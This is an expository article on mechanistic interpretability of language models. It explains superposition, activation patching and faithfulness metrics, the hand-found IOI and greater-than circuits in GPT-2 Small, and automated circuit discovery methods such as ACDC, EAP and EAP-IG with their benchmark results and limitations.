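# Sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery: finding features and circuits in language models

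## Why single neurons are hard to read, and how circuits were first found by hand

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs from the numbers inside it. Training adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs are good, but it doesn't explain how the resulting network works. Two tools from 2023 shape much of the field's work on language models. Automated circuit discovery, whose best-known algorithm is ACDC, searches a model for the few internal connections that produce one behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a longer list of units, few of them active at once. Researchers developed both tools to address problems with an older approach, in which they inspected single neurons and traced connections by hand.

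### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the earlier layers.

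Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. A head gives each earlier token a weight (how strongly it "attends" to that token) by matching a query vector at the current position against a key vector at the earlier one. It then carries over content, called the value, from the tokens with high weights. The MLP block works on each position separately, and its hidden layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of what it reads from the stream and applies a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation.

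After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is e^(logit *i*) divided by the sum of e^(logit *j*) over all tokens *j*. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

Many papers in this literature study GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 117 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads. It is tiny by present standards, which makes it practical for researchers to analyze its individual parts.

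### Neurons with several meanings

The single neuron is the natural place to start reading a network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and after thousands of hours they judged that the typical neuron was understandable. Some neurons detected curves, and others detected dog heads. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To find out whether cats and cars share some subtle visual property, the team generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing obvious in common.

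A neuron like this is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

Neurons in language models looked harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer with 512 neurons that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

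The best-known explanation for why single neurons are hard to read is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or geometrically, its own direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number that fit at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, they interfere, and when one concept is active, others look faintly active too. The network can tolerate this interference if each concept is rare, because two concepts are then seldom active at once.

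Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks that had to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the concepts were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so a concept active at strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset can remove the positive ones.

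Superposition can happen in toy networks, but it may not explain the neurons of real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. Later writers have often dropped this caution. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, states without qualification that superposition is the reason MLP blocks are hard to interpret.

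Polysemantic neurons do not prove the superposition hypothesis, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can assign all its probability to the right token in A, but must split it evenly among three tokens in the other situations. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. Results from 2026 have also reopened the question of how hard individual neurons are to read.

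### Swapping values to find causes

Watching a component shows when it is active, but not whether the output depends on it. Researchers test that by intervening on the component, and the standard technique is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by asking which parts of a model make it complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

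1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP block, with the saved value.
3. See how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If a patch pushes the output towards "Paris", the patched component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The experiment cannot find components that handle what the two prompts have in common, such as being in English and asking for a place. To find the components that track language, one would instead patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro".

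The direction of the patch matters too. Putting Louvre values into the Colosseum run shows which components the answer "Rome" needs, while putting Colosseum values into the Louvre run shows which components are enough to bring "Rome" back. The two results can differ when two heads do the same job and either one is enough. Breaking one of them changes nothing because the other still works, so only the restoring experiment reveals them.

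Researchers use ablation, a blunter method than patching, to test what breaks when a component's contribution is removed. There are three common ways to replace that contribution. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's value from another prompt. Resample ablation is therefore the same as patching in the destructive direction.

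Setting a component's output to zero is not a neutral choice, because later layers may rely on its usual output as a constant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the set of prompts and keeps whatever stays the same. Resample ablation keeps what the two prompts share, and has the further advantage of inserting a value that the model actually produces on some input.

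The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate this with sentences whose next word is a person's name. Zero ablation also disables the components that establish that a name comes next, so a circuit must include them to pass the test. Mean ablation over prompts that all call for a name preserves their effect, so the circuit only has to account for *which* name.

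### Scoring a circuit

To find circuits, researchers represent a model as a computational graph, with nodes (heads, MLP blocks or neurons) connected by edges that carry information between them. A circuit is a small part of this graph meant to account for one behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to the alternatives, partly because components add their outputs to the residual stream and so contribute roughly additively to the logits. In contrast, the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of metric can also change which part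 of the model looks important. In GPT-2 XL, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of a sentence's subject stands out much more when the metric is probability than when it is logit difference.

A logit difference sees only the tokens that the researcher picked. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the whole output. If P is the full model's probability for each token and Q the ablated model's, it is

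KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) ),

with the sum over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows with any departure, helpful or harmful. It also picks up changes that have nothing to do with the task.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit retains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

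faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(empty) ) / ( m(model) − m(empty) ),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Suppose that the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.4 and the empty circuit 1.0. Faithfulness is then 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. Without the subtraction it would come out at 0.85, because the circuit would get credit for performance that survives with no circuit at all. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Usage varies: *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the KL divergence itself under the name of faithfulness, so that the best score is 0.

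### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 Small

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not with "John", the subject. On 100,000 such prompts, which the team generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. These figures compare only the two names; the mean probability of the correct name was 49%.

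The team used path patching to work backwards from the output. Path patching is a narrower form of activation patching that changes a head's direct effect on one chosen target and blocks its indirect effects through other heads. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names, where no name is repeated and so there is no right answer.

A first sweep over all the heads, measuring each one's effect on the logits, found a handful that mattered. Three of them, called name mover heads, raised the logit difference. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. Two others, called negative name movers, lowered the logit difference because they lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team guessed that this hedges against confident mistakes.

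Another sweep, this time over the inputs to the name movers' queries, showed why they attend to Mary and not to John. It found four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. These heads attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to him by passing on his name and, with more effect, his position in the sentence. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' inputs led to duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first, and to induction heads, which detect the repetition less directly. Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", which they can find because previous token heads have already copied "John" into that token's position.

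To check whether they had missed any heads that do the same job, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup name movers, which do not normally do this job, to the circuit. Including the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, the full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

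If the account is right and the model picks the name that occurs only once, a second "Mary" should cause more errors. As predicted, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Adding an extra "John" did not have this effect.

With everything else mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which the team reported as 87% of the model's performance. The circuit did worse on a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, this should hurt both equally. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well on faithfulness,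 so a circuit can score well and still be missing parts. The study also left the MLP blocks unexplained, although ablating all of them after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

The 87% score also depends on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit using edges instead of nodes, resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and all token positions instead of selected ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. Even with the original method, scores for individual prompts varied widely around the average.

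IOI has nevertheless become the field's standard task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it, partly because the answer is a single token and results can be compared against a known circuit.

### Two jobs to automate

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this kind of study as three steps. Researchers first pick a behaviour, prompts that bring it out and a metric. They then decide which units to treat as nodes. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove every node and edge the behaviour doesn't need. The paper says that finding earlier circuits took "considerable effort and intuition", and patching takes the most time. Even with whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. A program can search these for the connections that matter, and the team built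 ACDC to do this.

A faster search doesn't help researchers choose which units to build circuits from. Wang and colleagues could work out what their attention heads do largely because an attention pattern shows where a head is reading from. MLP blocks have no equivalent pattern, and a circuit of polysemantic neurons could have every edge correct and still explain very little. Researchers took up sparse autoencoders to find more interpretable units.

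## ACDC: recovering known circuits in GPT-2 Small edge by edge

Conmy and colleagues divide a circuit study into three steps, and ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates only the last, the patching. Researchers still choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the nodes. The team tested ACDC mostly on behaviours whose circuits were already known, checking whether it found the same edges. The main result is for a small arithmetic task in GPT-2 Small.

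### Greater-than, solved by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their metric, the probability difference, is the total probability of years after the start year minus that of the start year and earlier years. It runs from −1 to 1, and the model averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences.

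Patching needs a second set of prompts that lack the information under study. The team made one by changing the last two digits of every start year to 01. Nearly every year in the 1700s comes after 1701, so a component that receives 01 instead of 32 lacks the information needed to rule out the years before 32.

Path patching backwards from the output showed that the last four MLP blocks (numbers 8 to 11, counting from 0) had the largest direct effects, along with one attention head. An MLP block cannot read earlier positions in the text, so it depends on other components for the start year. Further patching identified a handful of heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. Blocks 9 and 10 then raise the probability of every later year, and block 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start. Block 8 acts mainly through its effect on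 the other three. In block 10, the ten most important neurons together roughly compute the comparison, though no single neuron does.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues sent the real sentence along the circuit's paths and the 01 version everywhere else. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the original. With the two inputs swapped, it fell to −0.366. GPT-2 Small also uses the same components where it shouldn't. When given the year a war ended and asked when the war started, the model still predicts later years.

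### The algorithm

ACDC takes the computational graph, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't (such as the 01 sentences), and a threshold τ (tau). It runs the model on the corrupted prompts once and stores every activation. It then searches the graph as follows.

1. Start with the whole graph as the current circuit.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
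3. Go to the next node and list the edges that enter it.
4. Remove one of these edges. The node now receives the stored corrupted value along that edge, while the sender's other edges stay as they were.
5. Run the model on the real prompts and compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced circuit's output, averaged over the prompts. Subtract the KL divergence from before the removal.
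6. If the increase is smaller than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
7. Repeat for the node's remaining edges, then move on to the next node.

The edges left at the end form the circuit. Starting from the output helps because once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so its incoming edges all fail the test and ACDC removes them too.

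In a hypothetical graph, heads A and B take input from the prompt, head C from A and B, and the output from B and C. The threshold τ is 0.10.

| Edge tested | KL before | KL without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| B → output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | drop |
| B → C | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | drop |
| A → C | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.84 | keep |

The result is the chain A → C → output. Its KL divergence of 0.11 exceeds τ because the threshold limits the increase from each removal, not the total. Over thousands of edges, these small increases add up. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies ACDC to the Pythia family of open language models. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a threshold of about 0.0006 led to a circuit with a KL divergence of 0.50, roughly 800 times the threshold.

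### Why the order of testing can matter

ACDC is a greedy search that keeps or removes one edge at a time and never revisits a choice. This causes problems when two components do the same job.

Suppose that an MLP block M receives a signal of strength 1.0 from a primary head and 0.9 from a backup head. M adds the two but caps the total at 1. On the corrupted prompts, both heads send 0. M's output is 1 with both edges in place. Removing the backup edge leaves it at 1, removing the primary edge lowers it to 0.9, and removing both lowers it to 0. Suppose also that the KL divergence is 0 without the backup, 0.05 without the primary and 0.80 without either, and that τ is again 0.10.

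If ACDC tests the primary head first, the increase is only 0.05, so it drops that edge. Removing the backup would now add 0.75, so the backup stays. If ACDC tests the backup first, it drops the backup with no increase and has to keep the primary. The order of testing therefore determines which of the two heads appears to be the mechanism. A stricter threshold of 0.03 would keep the primary in either order, but ACDC would still drop the backup.

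Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy transformer with this kind of redundancy, which they call an OR gate because either input is enough. ACDC found one of the two inputs, as expected. The order also mattered in one of their experiments on a trained model, where ACDC found better circuits when it went through the heads of each layer in ascending order.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. They extracted 30 circuits per task with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits disagreed. They then repeated this with a version of ACDC that tests every edge twice, by corrupting it in a clean run and by restoring it in a corrupted run. Restoring either input of an OR gate brings the signal back, so the restoring test can find both. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges,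 pairs from the ordinary version disagreed on about 22 more edges than pairs from the two-way version, which is a small part of the circuit. The two-way circuits were also no more faithful than the ordinary ones, so a faithfulness score does not show whether a redundant part is missing.

### What ACDC recovered

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. The paper's abstract reports this result, but the hand-found circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so the run recovered about a quarter of them. The run also used probability difference as its metric instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585, and probability difference did poorly at most other thresholds.

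For IOI, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, the team used 50 prompts from a single template and corrupted them by substituting three unrelated names. With KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 in the circuit found by hand. It included none of the negative name movers, the heads that lower the correct answer's logit. A threshold of about 0.004 added these, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included several heads that the hand analysis had not listed. Those heads could be false positives or parts of the circuit that the researchers overlooked.

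When the metric was logit difference, ACDC found no negative name movers at any threshold. These heads oppose the right answer, so removing them increases the logit difference. ACDC treats that increase as an improvement and always drops their edges. KL divergence increases whether a removal helps or hurts the right answer, but the negative heads affect it so little that ACDC keeps them only at a low threshold.

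The docstring task uses a four-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP blocks. Given a Python function and the beginning of its documentation, the model must name the next argument. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had traced the task by hand to a circuit with 37 edges, and ACDC found one with 34. ACDC's circuit included the main heads of the manual circuit and a head that the two researchers had added later to improve performance, but it missed a supporting head.

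The two circuits match very well, but neither does the task. The full model's mean logit difference is 0.48, while ACDC's circuit scores −1.7 and the manual one −1.6, so both favour a wrong name on average. ACDC needed 258 edges to get a circuit that performed as well as the model, with a logit difference of 0.58.

Induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, had no complete reference circuit. The team therefore compared circuits by size and by KL divergence from the model's output, using a two-layer model with 305 edges. Above about 20 edges, ACDC's circuits matched the output slightly better than same-sized circuits from two rival methods.

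The remaining two tests used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known in advance. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. ACDC did badly on both with corrupted prompts, but with zero ablation it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold. A likely reason is that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024). An idle component therefore normally outputs zero, and zero ablation doesn't change it. That isn't true of GPT-2 Small, where zero ablation made ACDC's results worse.

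### Hits, false alarms and two rivals

A single run at a well-chosen threshold is weak evidence of how good a method is, so Conmy and colleagues compared methods across thresholds, checking every edge against the reference circuit. The hit rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that a method keeps, and the false alarm rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Loosening the threshold raises both. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate gives an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it, the AUC, is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing. The team connected the points on each curve in the most pessimistic way, which can push the AUC below 0.5.

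The 68-edge circuit for greater-than has a hit rate of 68/262 ≈ 0.26 and a false alarm rate of 0. Because almost every edge in the model lies outside the reference circuit, even a 1% false alarm rate would mean more than 320 wrong edges, more than the 262 in the reference circuit.

The team adapted two older methods to compare with ACDC. The first, Subnetwork Probing, comes from *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021), which looked for small parts of a language model that are enough for a linguistic task such as labelling parts of speech. In the adapted version, each node gets a mask between 0 and 1. At 1 the node passes on its normal activation, at 0 the corrupted one, and in between a blend of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the KL divergence low, with a penalty for every node that stays in. The method then rounds each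 mask to 0 or 1. Raising the penalty gives a smaller circuit, much as raising τ does in ACDC.

The other rival is Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) devised in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* to find attention heads that a model can do without. As adapted, it scores each component C by

importance(C) = average over prompts of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C |,

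where x is the prompt, x′ its corrupted version and F the metric. The bracket is the change that patching would make to the component's output, and the gradient ∂F/∂C is the metric's sensitivity to small changes in that output. Their product estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out, so one backward pass through the model can score every component. HISP then keeps the *k* highest-scoring components.

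These are the AUC scores for edges. "Task metric" means logit difference for IOI and docstring, probability difference for greater-than, and distance from the correct output for the Tracr models.

| Task | Metric | Replacement values | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | corrupted prompt | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | corrupted prompt | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
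| IOI | KL divergence | corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | task metric | corrupted prompt | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-than | task metric | corrupted prompt | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | task metric | corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | zeros | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | zeros | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
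| IOI | KL divergence | zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Tracr, share of x | task metric | corrupted prompt | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, list reversal | task metric | corrupted prompt | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Tracr, share of x | task metric | zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, list reversal | task metric | zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, ACDC comes first on all three language tasks. Changing only the metric can put it last on two of them. The 0.461 for greater-than comes from the same combination of metric and replacement values that produced the 68-edge circuit. The team concluded that ACDC is "not robust" and recommended KL divergence as the least flawed metric they had tried.

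Scoring by edges disadvantages Subnetwork Probing and HISP, because both select whole nodes and the comparison then counts every edge between them. But ACDC also led when scored by nodes, at least with KL divergence and corrupted prompts. On IOI it scored 0.880, against 0.842 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.668 for HISP.

A search that tries thousands of combinations might also produce a circuit for a behaviour that the model does not have. Cao, Sanh and Rush had checked for this by also running their method on a scrambled model. The subnetworks for different linguistic tasks were concentrated in particular layers of the trained model but spread evenly across the layers of the scrambled one. Conmy and colleagues ran a similar control on the induction task. They shuffled the weights inside each attention layer and the MLP biases, which destroys what the model has learned but leaves the typical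 size of its activations about the same. They then used each method to search this "reset network" for a circuit that would reproduce the original model's output.

All the methods did much better on the trained model, so they were detecting structure it had learned. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also had some success on the reset network, mainly with zero ablation. The team took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

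### An unreliable answer key

All the AUC scores for language tasks are calculated on the assumption that the hand-found circuits are correct. Conmy and colleagues doubted this, and expected the circuits to include some unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use the same three circuits in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* for lack of anything better, and call them an "imperfect reference standard".

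Some of the reference edges were not findings of the original studies, and choosing them differently would have changed every method's score. The IOI study described groups of heads and the links between them. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, which together with the MLP blocks came to 1,041 edges. For greater-than, the original circuit allowed every earlier component to influence where the middle-layer heads attend. Those edges would have made up more than half the circuit, so the team included only the ones from early MLP blocks, which they called a compromise.

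The original studies also tested their circuits in different ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven papers, including those that introduced ACDC and the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. ACDC replaces single edges at all positions with values from a corrupted prompt, whereas the IOI study mean-ablated whole heads at selected positions. Even flawless searches may well find different circuits under these two tests.

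*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked how often the reference circuits give the same answer as the full model on new prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. The reference circuit matched the model 99% of the time on IOI but only 34% on docstring, where ACDC's circuits of the same size averaged 36%. Docstring is the language-model task on which ACDC had its highest AUC, but its reference circuit usually fails to give the model's answer, so a method that found a better circuit would lose points for differing from the reference.

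The same study casts doubt on KL divergence as a guide for the search. Geng and colleagues ran ACDC 30 times on each of four language tasks and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from those runs. In 20.6% of pairs, the circuit with the lower KL divergence agreed with the model's answers less often on new prompts. The difference in those pairs was small, averaging under one percentage point, but it means that a more thorough search for low KL divergence will not always lead to a better circuit.

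One solution is to build models whose circuits are known but whose weights look more natural than Tracr's. Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers of this kind. During training they swapped activations between inputs, both in a reference program and in the transformer, and penalised the transformer whenever the two gave different results. They also penalised it if swapping the activations of a component outside the intended circuit changed the output. On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas the comparison on hand-found circuits had been inconclusive. The result supports ACDC, but gradients in these models are unusually small, which may put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage, and each model is tiny and performs a single task.

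### What is left for people to do

ACDC outputs a list of edges. For the greater-than task, the list can show that certain heads feed the late MLP blocks, which feed the output, but not that the heads carry the start year or that the blocks favour later years. Hanna and colleagues learned what the heads and blocks do by examining where the heads attend and which years each component makes more likely.

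In an early study that applied ACDC to a new problem, the algorithm found a circuit and the researchers then tested it. Chris Mathwin and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They wrote 100 prompts and a corrupted set that used "that person" instead of a name, and they split the graph by token position as well as by component. In the circuit ACDC returned, information about the name passes through the position of the word "is" before reaching the end of the sentence. This route is not obvious, because "is" doesn't indicate gender. The researchers then confirmed in the unpatched model that two heads in the middle layers attend from later words to the name, and that two late heads attend to "is". They also tested the route with path patching.

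A person also has to choose the threshold, which is hard when no reference circuit exists. For each Pythia model, *Many Circuits* tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001 and discarded any threshold if another gave a smaller circuit that also matched the model more closely. It then chose one of the rest. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three.

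Trying many settings takes a lot of compute because ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Recovering the nine-head IOI circuit took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. In the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the graph has about 80,000 edges. The whole extraction for *Many Circuits*, which covered five models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and one main task, took about 736 GPU-hours.

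## Gradient and learned methods that replaced edge-by-edge testing

ACDC has to rerun the model many times. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counted between 3,401 and 19,940 reruns for each of ten behaviours in GPT-2 Small. The problem is much worse in larger models, because each run takes longer and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Most later methods instead score all the edges or components together, either by estimating the scores from gradients or by learning them through training.

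### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced ACDC's test with an estimate. Let L be the metric, e the value that an edge carries on the clean prompt, and e′ its value on the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge changes the metric by L(e′) − L(e). Over a short distance a curve stays close to its tangent, so

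L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

where the gradient comes from the clean run. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. HISP, one of the methods that ACDC competed against, uses the same product to score whole nodes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses it to score edges.

The saving comes from the way a transformer adds things up. A node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so patching the edge from node u to node v shifts v's input by exactly the change in u's output. The attribution score of the edge is therefore

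score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of L with respect to v's input).

One run on each prompt gives all the outputs, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each of the roughly 32,000 scores is then a product of numbers already in memory. EAP averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute values.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the other. EAP did this well even though its estimates were not very accurate. On the docstring task, its attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Scores can be the wrong size and still rank the right edges near the top. Syed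 and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better on docstring than EAP alone.

### Zero gradients and how to avoid them

The tangent gives a poor estimate of the effect of patching if the curve bends between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose the metric is m = min(z, 1), which rises with z until z reaches 1 and then stays flat. The clean value of z is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, so patching lowers m from 1 to 0. But the gradient at z = 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and would discard it, even though the whole metric depends on it.

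When the metric is KL divergence, EAP gives every edge a score of 0, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is 0. EAP therefore cannot use the metric that had worked best for ACDC.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) solved this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. The technique averages the gradient along the path between the corrupted and clean values. In the example, the gradient is 1 from z = 0 to z = 1 and 0 from there to z = 3, so the average is 1/3. The score is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which matches the actual drop of 1.

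A computer has to approximate this average with a limited number of points. Only one of five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0) is on the slope, so the estimated drop is 0.6. With a hundred points, the estimate is 0.99.

EAP-IG, the method for circuits, blends the token vectors of the two prompts, runs the model on several blends and averages the gradients. Moving each edge's value separately would take a lot of computation. Activations deeper in the network don't necessarily move in a straight line as the blend changes, so the exact result in the example is not guaranteed for a real edge. But the gradients are no longer all zero, even with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues used five blends, so the gradient calculation takes about five times as much computation as in EAP.

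They tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small and judged the circuits by faithfulness. The largest differences were on two tasks:

- **Subject-verb agreement** ("The keys on the cabinet" → "are"). EAP's circuits had no faithfulness at all until they reached 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block, which the task needs, and many of the heads they included had no input.
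- **Hypernymy** ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"). With 2,000 edges, the EAP-IG circuit based on KL divergence was fully faithful, and EAP's was about half as faithful.

On IOI, EAP-IG was no better than EAP. With logit difference as the metric, the circuits from both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues also found that even when EAP's circuits were unfaithful, they shared most of their nodes with circuits found by causal interventions. The AUC scores that had favoured EAP measure this kind of overlap, so they could not show that the circuits were unfaithful.

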